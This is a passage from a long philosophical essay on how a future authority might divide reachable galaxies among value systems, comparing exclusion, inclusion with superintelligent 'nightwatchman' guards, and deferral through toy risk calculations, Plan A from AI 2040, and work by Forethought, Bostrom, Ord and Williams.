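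The cases also suggest that a refusal can do harm even if it takes nothing away. The people whom the French employer ruled out had never had the job, but the court still fined him. They could at least apply elsewhere, and Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne point out that the harm would be much greater if every employer in the country did the same. V's holders would have only one authority to apply to.

Supporters of exclusion can reply with Sachs's example of doctors. A medical licence is a precaution against people, and hardly anyone calls it discrimination. But licensing boards test each applicant's skills, and anyone can train for the test. An authority that worked the same way would judge V's holders by what they do, which is a different policy from excluding them for what they believe.

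### A burden that nobody can meet

If V's holders must prove that they are safe, so must the holders of W and X and the members of the authority. The authority could exempt established value systems, much as the American chemicals law exempted from routine testing more than 60,000 substances on the market before 1979. Sachs says this exemption had no basis in toxicology. Established value systems have a longer record, but it is weak evidence of what their holders would do alone in a galaxy, because they built that record on Earth, where neighbours could object or fight back.

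If the authority exempts nobody and nobody can pass, the cosmos stays empty. Peppiatt would accept this until someone demonstrates robust safeguards against suffering. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's article on the dangers of settling space, takes the opposite view. It accepts that planning should consider the risk of vast suffering, but warns that arguments based on that risk could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

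An empty cosmos would also satisfy people who want a permanent nature reserve, without requiring them to prove that their own plan was safe.

The best reply is that the test need not be so hard. Regulators approve drugs, pesticides and airports because the law requires acceptable risk and specifies what an applicant has to show. Forethought suggests that AIs could one day enforce a treaty indefinitely, if each side could inspect them and confirm that they would be loyal to the treaty. A group with any values could then pass the test by accepting AI guards that would stop it from creating beings who suffer. But V's holders could accept the guards too, so exclusion would last only until the guards were ready, and until then it would apply to everyone.

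Applicants could also pass by changing themselves. Forethought expects that people will probably be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and might fix some of them permanently. V's holders could make themselves permanently unwilling to do anything abhorrent. This might reassure the authority, but then the easiest groups to approve would be those that could never change their minds.

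### An exclusion that becomes permanent

A wrongful exclusion can be corrected only if there is something left to give the excluded party. Once W and X own every galaxy, the authority can admit that it was wrong about V but has nothing to offer, and if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, it can't take anything back. In that case, r in the earlier calculation falls to zero. Excluding V then has a 10% chance of ending in a lasting catastrophe, compared with 9% for including it, so the argument from reversibility slightly favours inclusion.

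This could also happen without settlement. Forethought describes how a government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. A group that kept V out for a trial period could do the same. Forethought also expects that most future beings will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, so the group could create a population in which nobody holds V's values or wants to hear from anyone who does.

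Supporters of exclusion can answer by proposing a reserve. The authority might give W and X 80 of the 100 galaxies and keep the other 20 empty until V's holders pass the test. Forethought suggests more broadly that people might delay widespread settlement and restrict resource grabs in space to keep their options open. A reserve would make r large again, as long as somebody could keep W's ships out of it.

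It would also create a conflict of interest. If V's holders never passed the test, the holders of W and X would expect to divide the reserve between them. They would therefore have a reason to keep failing V's holders, and should have no say in the test. The authority could promise to leave the 20 galaxies empty forever if V's holders failed, but everyone except those who want a nature reserve would see that as a waste.

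### Judges who are probably wrong about something

Even an authority with nothing to gain might get V wrong. Williams notes that the Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they still crucified people and kept slaves. They had made real progress but did not know how much was left to make. He thinks we are in the same position.

He backs this up with a calculation. Suppose we are 95% confident that our society is not making a catastrophic mistake about abortion, 95% confident about prisons, 95% confident about world poverty, and so on for 15 independent issues. The chance that we are right about all of them is

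0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so we are more likely than not to be badly wrong somewhere. The figure depends on the issues being independent. If someone who reasons well about prisons also tends to reason well about poverty, the chance of being right about everything is higher. Williams thinks it is actually lower, because the full list would be much longer than 15 and some of the possible mistakes are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently.

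The authority's members would therefore probably judge V by standards that contain at least one serious error they can't identify, and V might look abhorrent to them because of that error. Sachs notes that strong precaution needs a "decider" to rule on whether an applicant has met the burden, and that its supporters have rarely addressed who should decide. Unlike the American drug regulator, which sells no drugs of its own, the authority would be made up of people who each hold some value system.

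The best reply is that Williams' argument applies to everybody. V's holders are probably wrong about something too, and so are the people who want to include them. Powerful people committed many of the past wrongs that Williams lists, such as conquest and torture, while sincerely believing they were right. These wrongs show what can happen when people with bad values control a lot of resources, which is what supporters of exclusion fear. So the argument gives reason to worry about wrongful inclusion as well as wrongful exclusion.

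Williams does not think caution solves the problem. A society that tried to affect the world as little as possible might be less likely to commit anything like murder or slavery, but it would fail in any duty to improve the world. He would rather make policies easy to change. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 and the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment giving it that power. Permanently excluding or including V would repeat that mistake.

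Williams recommends sunset clauses, which end a policy automatically unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it. For example, an exclusion of V could lapse after 50 years unless the authority renewed it. Supporters of the exclusion would have to make their case again at each renewal, which would put part of the burden of proof back on them. V's holders would benefit only if there were still galaxies left to settle when the exclusion lapsed.

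## The case for inclusion as the safe default

Even if an exclusion lapses every 50 years unless the authority renews it, V's holders still have to wait while other people decide about them. Supporters of inclusion object to this however well it works. V's holders have the same standing as the authority's members and don't need anyone's approval to live by their own values. Nobody else has to agree with those values to let them do so, and stopping them means using power against people who have harmed no one. Whoever wants to exclude them should therefore have to justify it, and V's holders get their share unless someone gives a good enough reason.

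A cautious authority could accept this too. If Williams is right, its members probably hold at least one serious moral error, and letting people they disagree with carry on would protect the future against that error. But the philosophers who developed the argument were thinking about laws and churches, and it doesn't always apply to dividing up galaxies.

### The presumption of liberty

In *A Theory of Freedom* (1988), Stanley Benn imagined a man called Alan splitting pebbles on a public beach. Betty may ask what he is doing, but he doesn't owe her a justification. She would owe him one if she handcuffed him or took the pebbles away, even though he never justified himself to her. Gerald Gaus defended the same asymmetry in *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996), placing the burden of justification on whoever interferes, including a government. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg similarly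 advised legislators to leave people free, other things being equal.

If V's holders have their own ships, inclusion is a default in the full sense, because they go unless the authority makes the case for stopping them. This is the opposite of Sachs's reversed burden of proof. If they need the authority to supply the ships, they are like someone asking Betty for pebbles, and a presumption against interference doesn't help them.

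Benn's example also relies on there being plenty of pebbles. As with Locke's proviso, scarcity hardly matters while billions of galaxies are unclaimed. Towards the end of settlement, however, each group's claim would interfere with somebody, and the groups would all owe one another a justification.

The burden may also be easy to meet. Feinberg thought that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before the law may forbid the conduct that risks it, though the value of the conduct counts in its favor. No government would let a company run a plant that had a 10% chance of destroying a city. V's 10% chance of something abhorrent is at least as serious, and only its 10% chance of something precious weighs against it. The presumption protects real value systems more, because nobody has a figure like 10% for any of them. An authority would have only a suspicion, and it would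 have to explain why that was enough to justify exclusion.

None of this gives people who hold V any liberty over others. If they create beings who suffer, they are the ones interfering, and the presumption counts against them.

### The presumption of equality

In his essay *Equality* (1956), Isaiah Berlin imagined dividing a cake among ten people. He would need a reason to cut unequal slices, but not to cut equal ones. Berlin's point still helps V's holders if they need a grant, because the authority is then handing out shares, as Berlin is with the cake.

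Feinberg was more doubtful. In *Social Philosophy* (1973), he argued that the burden depends on what we already believe about the people involved. Unequal treatment needs a reason if they seem alike in the ways that matter, but if they seem different, equal treatment needs one, as when a teacher gives the whole class the same mark. So if every candidate has the same odds as V, V's holders can demand the same treatment as everyone else. If V looks worse than the others, people will disagree about whether there is any presumption in its favour, and the authority will have to judge V after all.

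An authority could also satisfy Berlin's presumption of equality by giving nobody anything and keeping every group at home. Supporters of inclusion therefore need a further reason against holding everyone back, and the presumption of liberty is the obvious candidate. Their case needs liberty to justify letting anyone leave the planet, and equality to justify including V's holders among those who go.

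### The record of religious toleration

Supporters of inclusion can also cite European governments' attempts to impose what they considered the true religion. John Locke observed in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that every church is orthodox to itself, so every church will use a rule that lets the orthodox persecute everyone else. In France, the Edict of Nantes had given Protestants limited rights of worship in 1598. Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, and roughly 200,000 Protestants fled. Protestants still lived in France a century later, and in 1787 the crown let them marry legally again.

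This record makes toleration look somewhat better than it should, because people are more likely to remember the faiths that survived persecution than those that didn't, such as the Cathars. Toleration also tended to come after each side had found that it couldn't win, which might not happen in space if one group starts out far richer than the rest.

Locke himself would not tolerate atheists, whose oaths he considered worthless, or churches whose members owed obedience to a foreign ruler, by which he is usually thought to have meant Catholics. Hardly anyone now thinks he was right. His example is embarrassing for people who want to exclude V because they think it looks dangerous. He was about as tolerant as respectable opinion of his time allowed, and he too excluded people because they looked dangerous to others.

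Goldstein and Salib expect compromise between value systems to matter more in the far future than it does now, because there may be many more kinds of beings with a wider range of goals, and conflict between them could be more destructive. Voting and legislatures let groups strike bargains, and losers accept a result because they may win next time.

They also hope that people who live together will improve one another's values. Someone who wants to avoid an unwelcome moral truth can retreat to the desert, but he may die there and leave no followers. These risks favour people who engage in argument. In space, avoiding argument might carry almost no risk. A group with a galaxy that is easy to defend would have more resources than it could use in billions of years, and no need to talk to anyone. Toleration could keep the peace between such groups without improving their values.

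### Plan A's claims on space

One of the closest things to a published plan for inclusion appears in an epilogue and a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group released it in July 2026 under the name Plan A and calls it a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down AI research, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The epilogue and supplement deal with space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the group kept this material out of the main text because it feared that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

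The plan would hand out claims on space resources widely and let people sell them. Rules against slavery and torture would apply everywhere. The epilogue mentions setting aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. Apart from that, nobody would have to show that their values were good.

By one estimate, the reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. Split equally among 8 billion people, that is two and a half Milky Ways each. With that share, even the only adherent of a value system, as an eccentric like Benjamin Lay might be, could preserve almost anything they cared about. Broad inclusion therefore protects very well against wrongful exclusion.

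The same arithmetic makes wrongful inclusion close to certain if nothing prevents it. If only one person in 10,000 wanted to do something abhorrent, 800,000 such people would share the equivalent of 2 million Milky Ways. Their victims would depend almost entirely on the bans on slavery and torture for protection.

One reader of the plan objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. The reader thought the two bans were far from enough, and that even if nobody was tortured, a dogmatic society would waste most of its galaxies' potential. A defender replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values would spread. The defender pointed out that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to tolerate each other had worked better than most other deals. The defender also doubted any dogma would stay the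 same for more than a couple of thousand years.

Another participant found this last point too hopeful, and I think rightly, since believers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful.

Somebody among the world's billions of believers is bound to try it, and others might copy them to prove their own loyalty. The defender accepted that some of this would happen but expected it to affect only a small part of the cosmos. The comparison with all-out struggle is also a little too easy, because there are other alternatives. The critic suggested working out what people would want if they had thought about it for much longer, and building the plan around that.

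Another critic was more worried about governments. If the deal with China gives the country a share proportional to its population and lets its rulers do as they like with it, one dictator could have power over something like 10⁵² future people. Giving the claims to individuals would help only if the dictator couldn't take them away.

### Whether people could sell their claims

The proposal for shares that nobody can sell was a response to Plan A. The proposal's author argued that usable energy can ultimately be converted into years of life, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Many countries forbid people to sell their organs, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. The author would treat claims on space the same way, and would also stop people from using them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. Plan A's supplement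 considers only a waiting period before a sale, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

Another reader doubted that many people would sell, because there isn't enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Whether there is enough depends on the price. All the world's assets come to roughly $500 trillion, or $25,000 for each of the 20 billion galaxies. At that price, half the galaxies would cost $250 trillion, which no small group could raise. But the person who made this estimate thought the price could be as low as $250 a galaxy, and then half would cost $2.5 trillion, much less than the world's billionaires own. A later government could, however, declare sales at such a low price unfair and reverse them.

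A ban on sales would keep poverty from driving V's holders to sell, but it would also prevent anyone from buying out the 800,000 people with abhorrent plans.

### Counting people or counting views

Plan A gives claims to people. Someone who mainly fears losing a view that turns out to be right might prefer to give each view the same share, since a view can be right however few people hold it. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and 60% of people hold W, 35% hold X and 5% hold V.

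| How the authority counts | W's galaxies | X's galaxies | V's galaxies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One share per person | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| One share per view | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| One share per view, after W splits into four denominations | 67 | 17 | 17 |
| One share per person, after each of V's holders makes 19 copies | 31 | 18 | 51 |

Counting views makes V's share more than six times as large, but it also rewards groups for splitting. The authority would have to decide whether W's four denominations really disagree, which they might. Counting people avoids that question but rewards groups for increasing their numbers.

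Goldstein and Salib discuss a similar problem with voting. AIs are cheap to produce, and their makers can adjust their preferences, so under a rule of one vote per AI, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, because their votes would duplicate that person's. AIs with preferences of their own could vote, but the law might cap their combined share or limit how fast they reproduce. An authority could apply the same rules when sharing out galaxies. But if AIs with their own preferences matter as much as people do, a cap on their share would itself wrongly exclude some of them.

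A cut-off date would stop the race to multiply, but it would give a claim to everyone alive on a certain day and none to a child born the day after. Counting all future people goes too far the other way. If there will be a trillion of them, the 8 billion people alive now would get less than 1% between them. In Berlin's example, the ten people are already at the table, but the number of future people depends on who gets the galaxies, because some groups want enormous populations and others want a nature reserve. The authority therefore couldn't count the claimants before dividing the galaxies.

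### Grants that nobody can take back

One disadvantage of including V is that a galaxy is hard to recover. A remedy would be to lend V's holders a galaxy for a fixed period. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends sunset clauses like Williams' for major new global institutions, and gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. The temporary terms made it easier for other countries to join.

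Interim terms might work for a nearby star but would be much harder to enforce in another galaxy, given the delays and the defender's advantage. The settlers might also have created billions of people who have never lived anywhere else, and evicting them would be a serious wrong. If the authority wants to attach conditions to a grant, it has to send the means of enforcing them with the settlers.

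### A guard on every probe

That is the purpose of the "nightwatchman", the superintelligent guard that Forethought wants every probe to carry. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects property, enforces contracts and defends people from attack. Besides protecting property rights, the guard's short code would forbid settlers to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. The rule against destroying the universe is there because physics might allow someone to set off vacuum decay, a reaction that would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light.

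The guard would need enough power to defeat anyone else in its star system. It would watch for new industry and new AIs, check what people were using their computers for, and let no probe leave without a copy of the guard on board. Otherwise people could govern themselves as they liked. Forethought argues that the guards are necessary even if almost everybody behaves well, because there will be so many settlements. With a billion galaxies of a million settled systems each, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster per system would still produce about a thousand disasters.

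This is inclusion with conditions. V's holders could leave without proving anything about their values, but like everyone else, they could leave only with the guard.

Conditions could make inclusion much safer. Let c be the chance that the guard would stop V's holders from doing something abhorrent, if that is what they were going to do. Let b be the chance that its code would also forbid the thing of great worth. If nobody can correct mistakes afterwards, the chance of a catastrophe is

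including V with a guard: 0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.1 × b

If c is 80% and b is 10%, inclusion carries a 3% chance. Excluding V carries a 5% chance if people correct half of all wrongful exclusions, so inclusion is safer. If c is only 60% and b is 30%, inclusion carries a 7% chance and exclusion is safer. Inclusion is safer whenever c − b is larger than r, the chance of correcting a wrongful exclusion. Once other groups have taken every galaxy and r has fallen to zero, even a fairly poor guard would be enough to make inclusion safer.

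### Deciding what to forbid

The value of b depends on who writes the code, and those people would have the same blind spots as an authority that judged V directly. In Lay's day, a code that protected property would have protected slaveholders. Plan A bans slavery, but people today also own animals and AIs, and a later generation might be as appalled by owning one of these as we are by slavery.

Even a ban on torture is hard to write. Plan A's supplement says that superintelligent AIs might need to think hard about where the boundaries of torture and slavery lie. It raises the questions of which experiences count as negative and whether suffering might be acceptable when it is necessary for a very good life. The defender of the plan who favoured live and let live also mentioned a right to leave and a rule against brainwashing, but admitted that brainwashing was harder to define. Some people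 would call any strict religious upbringing brainwashing, so the rule could exclude many of the groups that toleration was meant to protect.

One critic asked why AIs that could answer these questions shouldn't also solve the rest of moral philosophy before anyone divided up the cosmos. A defender of the plan agreed that it was basically right to hand the problems to AIs, and said the scenario gave particular rules to make the picture more concrete. If so, the bans are placeholders, and the real proposal is to wait until somebody knows more.

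Rules of conduct still require less agreement than a verdict on whole value systems. People who disagree about what makes a life good may agree that nobody should torture children for fun. Goldstein and Salib imagine a federation with several levels, in which the rules become weaker as they cover more people. A code for the whole cosmos would contain only what nearly everyone accepts. It would deal well with obvious cruelty but badly with practices that some people find sacred and others abhorrent, and those practices are the most likely to raise suspicion about V.

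### The guard as a lock-in

Forethought concedes that the guards' code would be a lock-in. If the code were too broad or too hard to change, it could end moral progress, and Forethought is glad that no government in history has been able to fix its laws for good. If the code were too narrow or too easy to change, people would find ways around it or rewrite it. Forethought thinks the proposal may be close to the least lock-in that would still prevent catastrophe, but would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the code.

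Amending the code brings back the problem of counting. The guards could accept new prohibitions by vote, but the essay leaves the voting rule open. If a simple majority is enough and V's holders are 5% of the voters, the other 95% could outlaw whatever V's holders went to space to protect. If changes must be unanimous, V's holders could veto a ban on their own abuses.

The guards could also fail. Because each one could defeat everybody around it, a fault in a shared design would put every settlement at risk at once. Many different designs would avoid that but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. And some people would consider a life under permanent surveillance much worse, however narrow the code. If V's holders prized privacy or self-government above everything else, the condition that made it safe to include everyone else would come close to excluding them.

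Forethought suggests that the guards might eventually switch themselves off. As the universe expands, galaxies will drift so far apart that nothing done in one can affect another, so a disaster could no longer spread between them. On plausible theories of cosmology, most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But Forethought acknowledges that switching off the guards would leave nothing to prevent suffering within a galaxy. If V's holders wanted to do something abhorrent, they could wait until the guards were off and do it then.

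## The case for deferral as the safe default

Somebody has to write the guards' code before the first probe leaves. Forethought thinks this might mean holding the probes back until people have reflected on the rules, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature, because nobody will know until then which dangers the guards must prevent. The same reasoning supports deferring the whole allocation. If the authority makes no lasting allocation until it knows more, it can still avoid both wrongful inclusion and wrongful exclusion.

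Deferral also treats everybody alike. The holders of V, W and X all have to wait, and nobody has to decide in the meantime whether V is respectable.

Distance strengthens the case for deferral. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats a civilisation's reach as a fixed total distance, set by how far light leaving now could ever travel in an expanding universe. The flight out and each later message use up part of that distance. If ships travel at almost the speed of light, a colony can report home only if it is within half the total distance, and can receive a reply only if it is within a third. A sphere with a third of the radius has 1/27 of the volume, so in more than 96% of the reachable cosmos, the authority could never learn of an abuse and get an order to stop it back to the colony. It would have to get its instructions right before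 the ships left, or send corrections without knowing whether anyone needed them.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

Economists call this advantage option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They argued that planners should adjust the expected benefits of development downward, because development removes the chance to act on later information. Claude Henry similarly showed that year that people who replace every uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

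A calculation with two periods shows how this works for V. Suppose V's share is worth −100 if its holders do something abhorrent with it, +100 if they protect something of great worth, and +5 if they are harmless. Excluding V is worth 0. The authority can decide now, or wait one period, find out what V's holders would do, and then decide:

include V now: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 4

exclude V for good: 0

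wait, then include V unless the use would be abhorrent: 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 14

Waiting is worth 14 and deciding now is worth 4, so the option to wait is worth 10. Even if waiting used up a tenth of everything the share could produce, it would still be worth 12.6. Waiting can be better even if the authority isn't confident of learning anything. If it has a chance q of finding out, and otherwise includes V, waiting is worth 0.9 × (4 + 10q), which is more than 4 whenever q is above about 4.4%.

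In Arrow and Fisher's case, a planner who refuses to develop a valley can still approve development later. But refusing V while other groups settle means they will take V's share, so refusal preserves the option only if it applies to everyone.

The calculation also assumes that information arrives during the wait. Harris and Holm's objection to precaution applies here, because while everyone stays at home, nobody can see how V's holders would use a share. The authority could watch how they run a town or a small settlement near the sun, but people may behave differently when they know that a galaxy depends on their behavior.

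### The long reflection and viatopia

The authority needs to know more than V's intentions. If Williams is right, the authority may also be wrong about what counts as abhorrent, and inspecting V would not correct that. To deal with this ignorance, Toby Ord and MacAskill have both proposed a "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what a flourishing society would be. In a 2022 passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, MacAskill thought it "worth spending many centuries" on this before taking irreversible steps such as spreading across the stars.

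Without such a pause, people might have very little time to decide how to divide up the galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so the effect would be much like leaving technology at its normal pace and keeping everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

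Goldstein and Salib suspect that a long reflection would be either illiberal or nothing new. Liberal societies already debate what is valuable and revise their answers, so on one reading the long reflection began centuries ago. On another, a superintelligent AI would do millions of years' worth of human reflection in an hour. If its conclusions astonished everyone, the authority in charge could force people to obey them, which would be illiberal, or it could let the AI argue its case like anyone else, in which case the AI might persuade nobody.

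The first of these criticisms is easier to answer. Ordinary debate may well improve people's values, but it can't improve the allocation if the ships leave before the debate has made progress. The problem of the astonishing verdict is harder, because an authority that waits until it knows more needs some way to tell when it does, and people who disagree about V will probably disagree about that too.

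In 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader aim he calls viatopia, an intermediate state of society from which people could steer towards a wonderful future without knowing in advance what it would look like. Viatopia might include material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, better collective decisions and many open options. A long reflection would be one version of it. Formally, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

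Goldstein and Salib question that threshold. They imagine a small group with good morals who could seize power and would then have a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. Markets and democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but only it could reach a formal viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option MacAskill's view recommends. MacAskill could reasonably reply that describing a good halfway point does not commit him to risking everything to reach it. The difficulty for V is that several policies fit the description of a good halfway point. A society where everyone waits keeps its options open, but so might one that sends out settlers with guards whose code people can amend.

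### Delaying claims on space

MacAskill's practical proposals are more modest than a pause of many centuries. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, he suggests that treaties, or the leading countries acting alone, could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them. The limits could be temporary, and they could apply only once AI has set off an explosion of progress or the space economy has grown to 1% of the Earth's.

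That second trigger might take effect sooner than he intends. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) puts the space economy at about $300 billion and world output in 2012 at about $72 trillion, so the ratio is already about 0.4%. Most of that money came from satellites and their services, so the limits could come into force before anyone had mined an asteroid. A trigger that counted only materials extracted in space would fit the purpose better.

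MacAskill also suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or on proof that the trip is for science. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance, since governments and companies don't seriously discuss large-scale settlement, presumably because they think it has almost no chance of happening within 10 to 30 years. The same disbelief makes stronger measures unlikely, and he expects the world will not choose to delay. Trying is still somewhat urgent because, as 80,000 Hours points out, getting everyone to agree to a period of reflection could be much harder once separate groups have rushed off to settle on their own.

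### Releasing the cosmos in stages

An authority could also allocate part of the cosmos now and defer the rest. According to *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, the space supplement to Plan A suggests releasing 10% of resources immediately, another 10% after a hundred years, another 10% after a thousand, and so on. The AI Futures Project lists that supplement under "Speculative Analysis", so the schedule is more a suggestion than a policy. *Contra* proposes a version based on distance. The authority would first allocate everything within 1,000 light years of Earth, then the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light years, and so on outwards. Some later competition or civic process would decide each round. People could fix mistakes between rounds, which they could not do after a single distribution.

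The two schemes release very different amounts at the start. With about 20 billion galaxies in reach, 10% is 2 billion galaxies. A sphere 1,000 light years in radius covers a small patch of the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across. If wrongful inclusion is the main worry, the shells are much safer. They are also better for learning, because news from the edge of the first shell takes 1,000 years to arrive, while news from other galaxies takes millions or billions. The authority could see what V's holders did with a nearby star before considering them for anything larger.

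The percentages are also a problem if "and so on" means that each date is ten times further off than the last, because the tenth round would then come in 10 billion years, after most of the galaxies had moved out of reach.

Both schemes have to protect the later rounds from the winners of the earlier ones. *Contra* accepts that people could use the resources they already hold to augment themselves, and that later rounds would need some adjustment to stay fair. W's holders could also ignore the schedule. If they receive 10 of the 100 galaxies in the first round, they will have far more energy than anyone still waiting on Earth, and they could use it to seize the other 90, which are unguarded. Staged release therefore depends on whether the authority can still enforce its rules after making some groups very powerful.

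### What a year of waiting costs

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what this costs in lives that people could otherwise have created. He took the Virgo Supercluster, which is only a small part of the reachable cosmos, to contain about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations a second out of each one, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of people who could be alive at once is then

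10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also estimated the loss for flesh-and-blood humans. With 10 billion of them living around each star, it is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

Bostrom did not conclude that people should hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay costs only a small fraction of what they could support, whereas a catastrophe could cost all of it. If galaxies stay usable for T years, a delay of D years loses a fraction D / T. Accepting the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of losing everything by p, where

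p > D / T

If the future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom gives this delay as a lower bound.

Another drawback of deferral is that distant galaxies recede beyond reach as the universe expands. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calls the region that people can still influence the "affectable universe". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord wrote that this region shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, but he rejected the loss as a reason for haste. At about four galaxies a year, a wait of 1,000 years would put about 4,000 galaxies out of reach and leave 99.99998% of them.

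The speed of the ships matters far more than the date they leave. Under the travel limits in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, a ship that always flies at 99% of the speed of light gets 99% as far as light would, so a fleet of such ships could reach about 97% of the volume light could reach. At Ord's rate, people would have to wait roughly 150 million years to lose as much as the remaining 3%. If they used a few centuries of reflection to build slightly faster ships, they could reach more galaxies than if they had left at once.

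All of this makes waiting look almost harmless, but only to a total utilitarian, who adds up value over the whole future and loses perhaps one part in 10 million of it if settlement is delayed by a century. Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares about people who are alive now or will exist anyway, but not about creating extra lives. People alive today might benefit from space settlement if a way to stop ageing were found before they died. Someone with this view would also want safety, but would have to balance it against speed, since a century's delay could mean that everyone now living misses out.

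Other value systems do better under a delay. People who want the cosmos kept as a nature reserve get exactly that for as long as the delay lasts. Bostrom assumed that the lives lost to delay would have been worth living, but someone who expects many of them to be miserable might regard every second of delay as a relief. V's holders could wait for centuries without much loss if they were numerous and secure, but not if their way of life was already dying out. Deferral applies the same rule to everyone, but some lose far more from it than others.

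### Someone might not wait

The greater danger is that somebody takes control while everyone else is reflecting. Let d be the chance of this, and let e be the chance that, if it doesn't happen, the authority still makes a catastrophic mistake about V at the end. The total risk of deferral is

d + (1 − d) × e

If d is 5% and e is 2%, the risk of waiting is 6.9%, which is lower than the 10% risk from including or excluding V immediately. If e stays at 2%, waiting stops being safer once d passes about 8.2%.

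On Bostrom's exchange rate, lowering the risk of a catastrophe over V by 3.1 percentage points would justify a delay of 31 million years if the catastrophe meant losing the whole future. If it destroyed only as much value as 5 galaxies out of 100 could hold, the same reduction would still justify a delay of about 1.5 million years. The lost starlight is therefore a minor part of what delay sacrifices, and d accounts for nearly all of the rest.

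A 10% risk is easy to beat, however, because it applies only if nobody can reduce the risks of the other two options. Excluding V carried a 5% risk if people could correct half of all wrongful exclusions, and including V with a fairly good guard carried a 3% risk. d would have to be below about 3.1% to beat the first figure and below about 1% to beat the second. Supporters of deferral can answer that the guard doesn't exist yet and that people would get one by waiting.

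The formula also counts every seizure of control as a catastrophe, though whoever took over could turn out to be tolerant. If only half of seizures ended badly, the risk of deferral in the example would fall from 6.9% to 4.4%. But people who seize a cosmos that everyone else has agreed to leave alone have shown that they break agreements, so it would be unwise to expect much tolerance from them.

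A longer wait gives people more time to learn, but also more time for something to go wrong. Suppose the chance of a mistake about V starts at 10% and halves with every century of reflection, while the chance that somebody seizes control is 1% per century.

| Length of the wait | Chance of a seizure by then | Chance of a mistake afterwards | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 10% | 10% |
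| 1 century | 1% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 3 centuries | 3.0% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 5 centuries | 4.9% | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 centuries | 9.6% | 0.01% | 9.6% |

The best of these waits lasts three centuries, and by the eleventh century the authority would have done better to decide at the start. The result is very sensitive to the risk of a seizure. At 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% a century, no wait would reduce the total risk. Nobody knows the real figure. Calm centuries seem possible if the world is already safe from calamity when the reflection starts. Ord and MacAskill's proposal assumes this safety, but achieving it is the difficult part.

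There is reason to think d would be high at first. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that once industry can copy itself, a one-year head start would be decisive. The commenter infers that no group with the technology would wait a year, any more than the United States would decide not to grow its economy for a century. If output doubled every six months, a group that cheated for a year would become four times as large as a rival that started out equal and kept its word.

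MacAskill is more hopeful about cooperation. He thinks the leaders of the United States and China would probably both want to slow explosive AI progress, since people already at the top have little reason to gamble on a new world order. Power stations and factories are hard to hide, so each side could see whether the other was keeping to an agreement and respond if it wasn't. Both sides would also have plenty to share, and he points out that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it.

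A single ship slipping away would matter less than a factory near the sun. Sandberg's results imply that over a billion light years, slightly faster ships could overtake one that had left years earlier, so the authority would have time to respond. But if a group used such a factory to secretly gather most of the sun's energy, nobody else might be able to respond.

### Holding everyone back

Waiting requires action here, because the authority has to stop W's ships and everyone else's for as long as the wait lasts.

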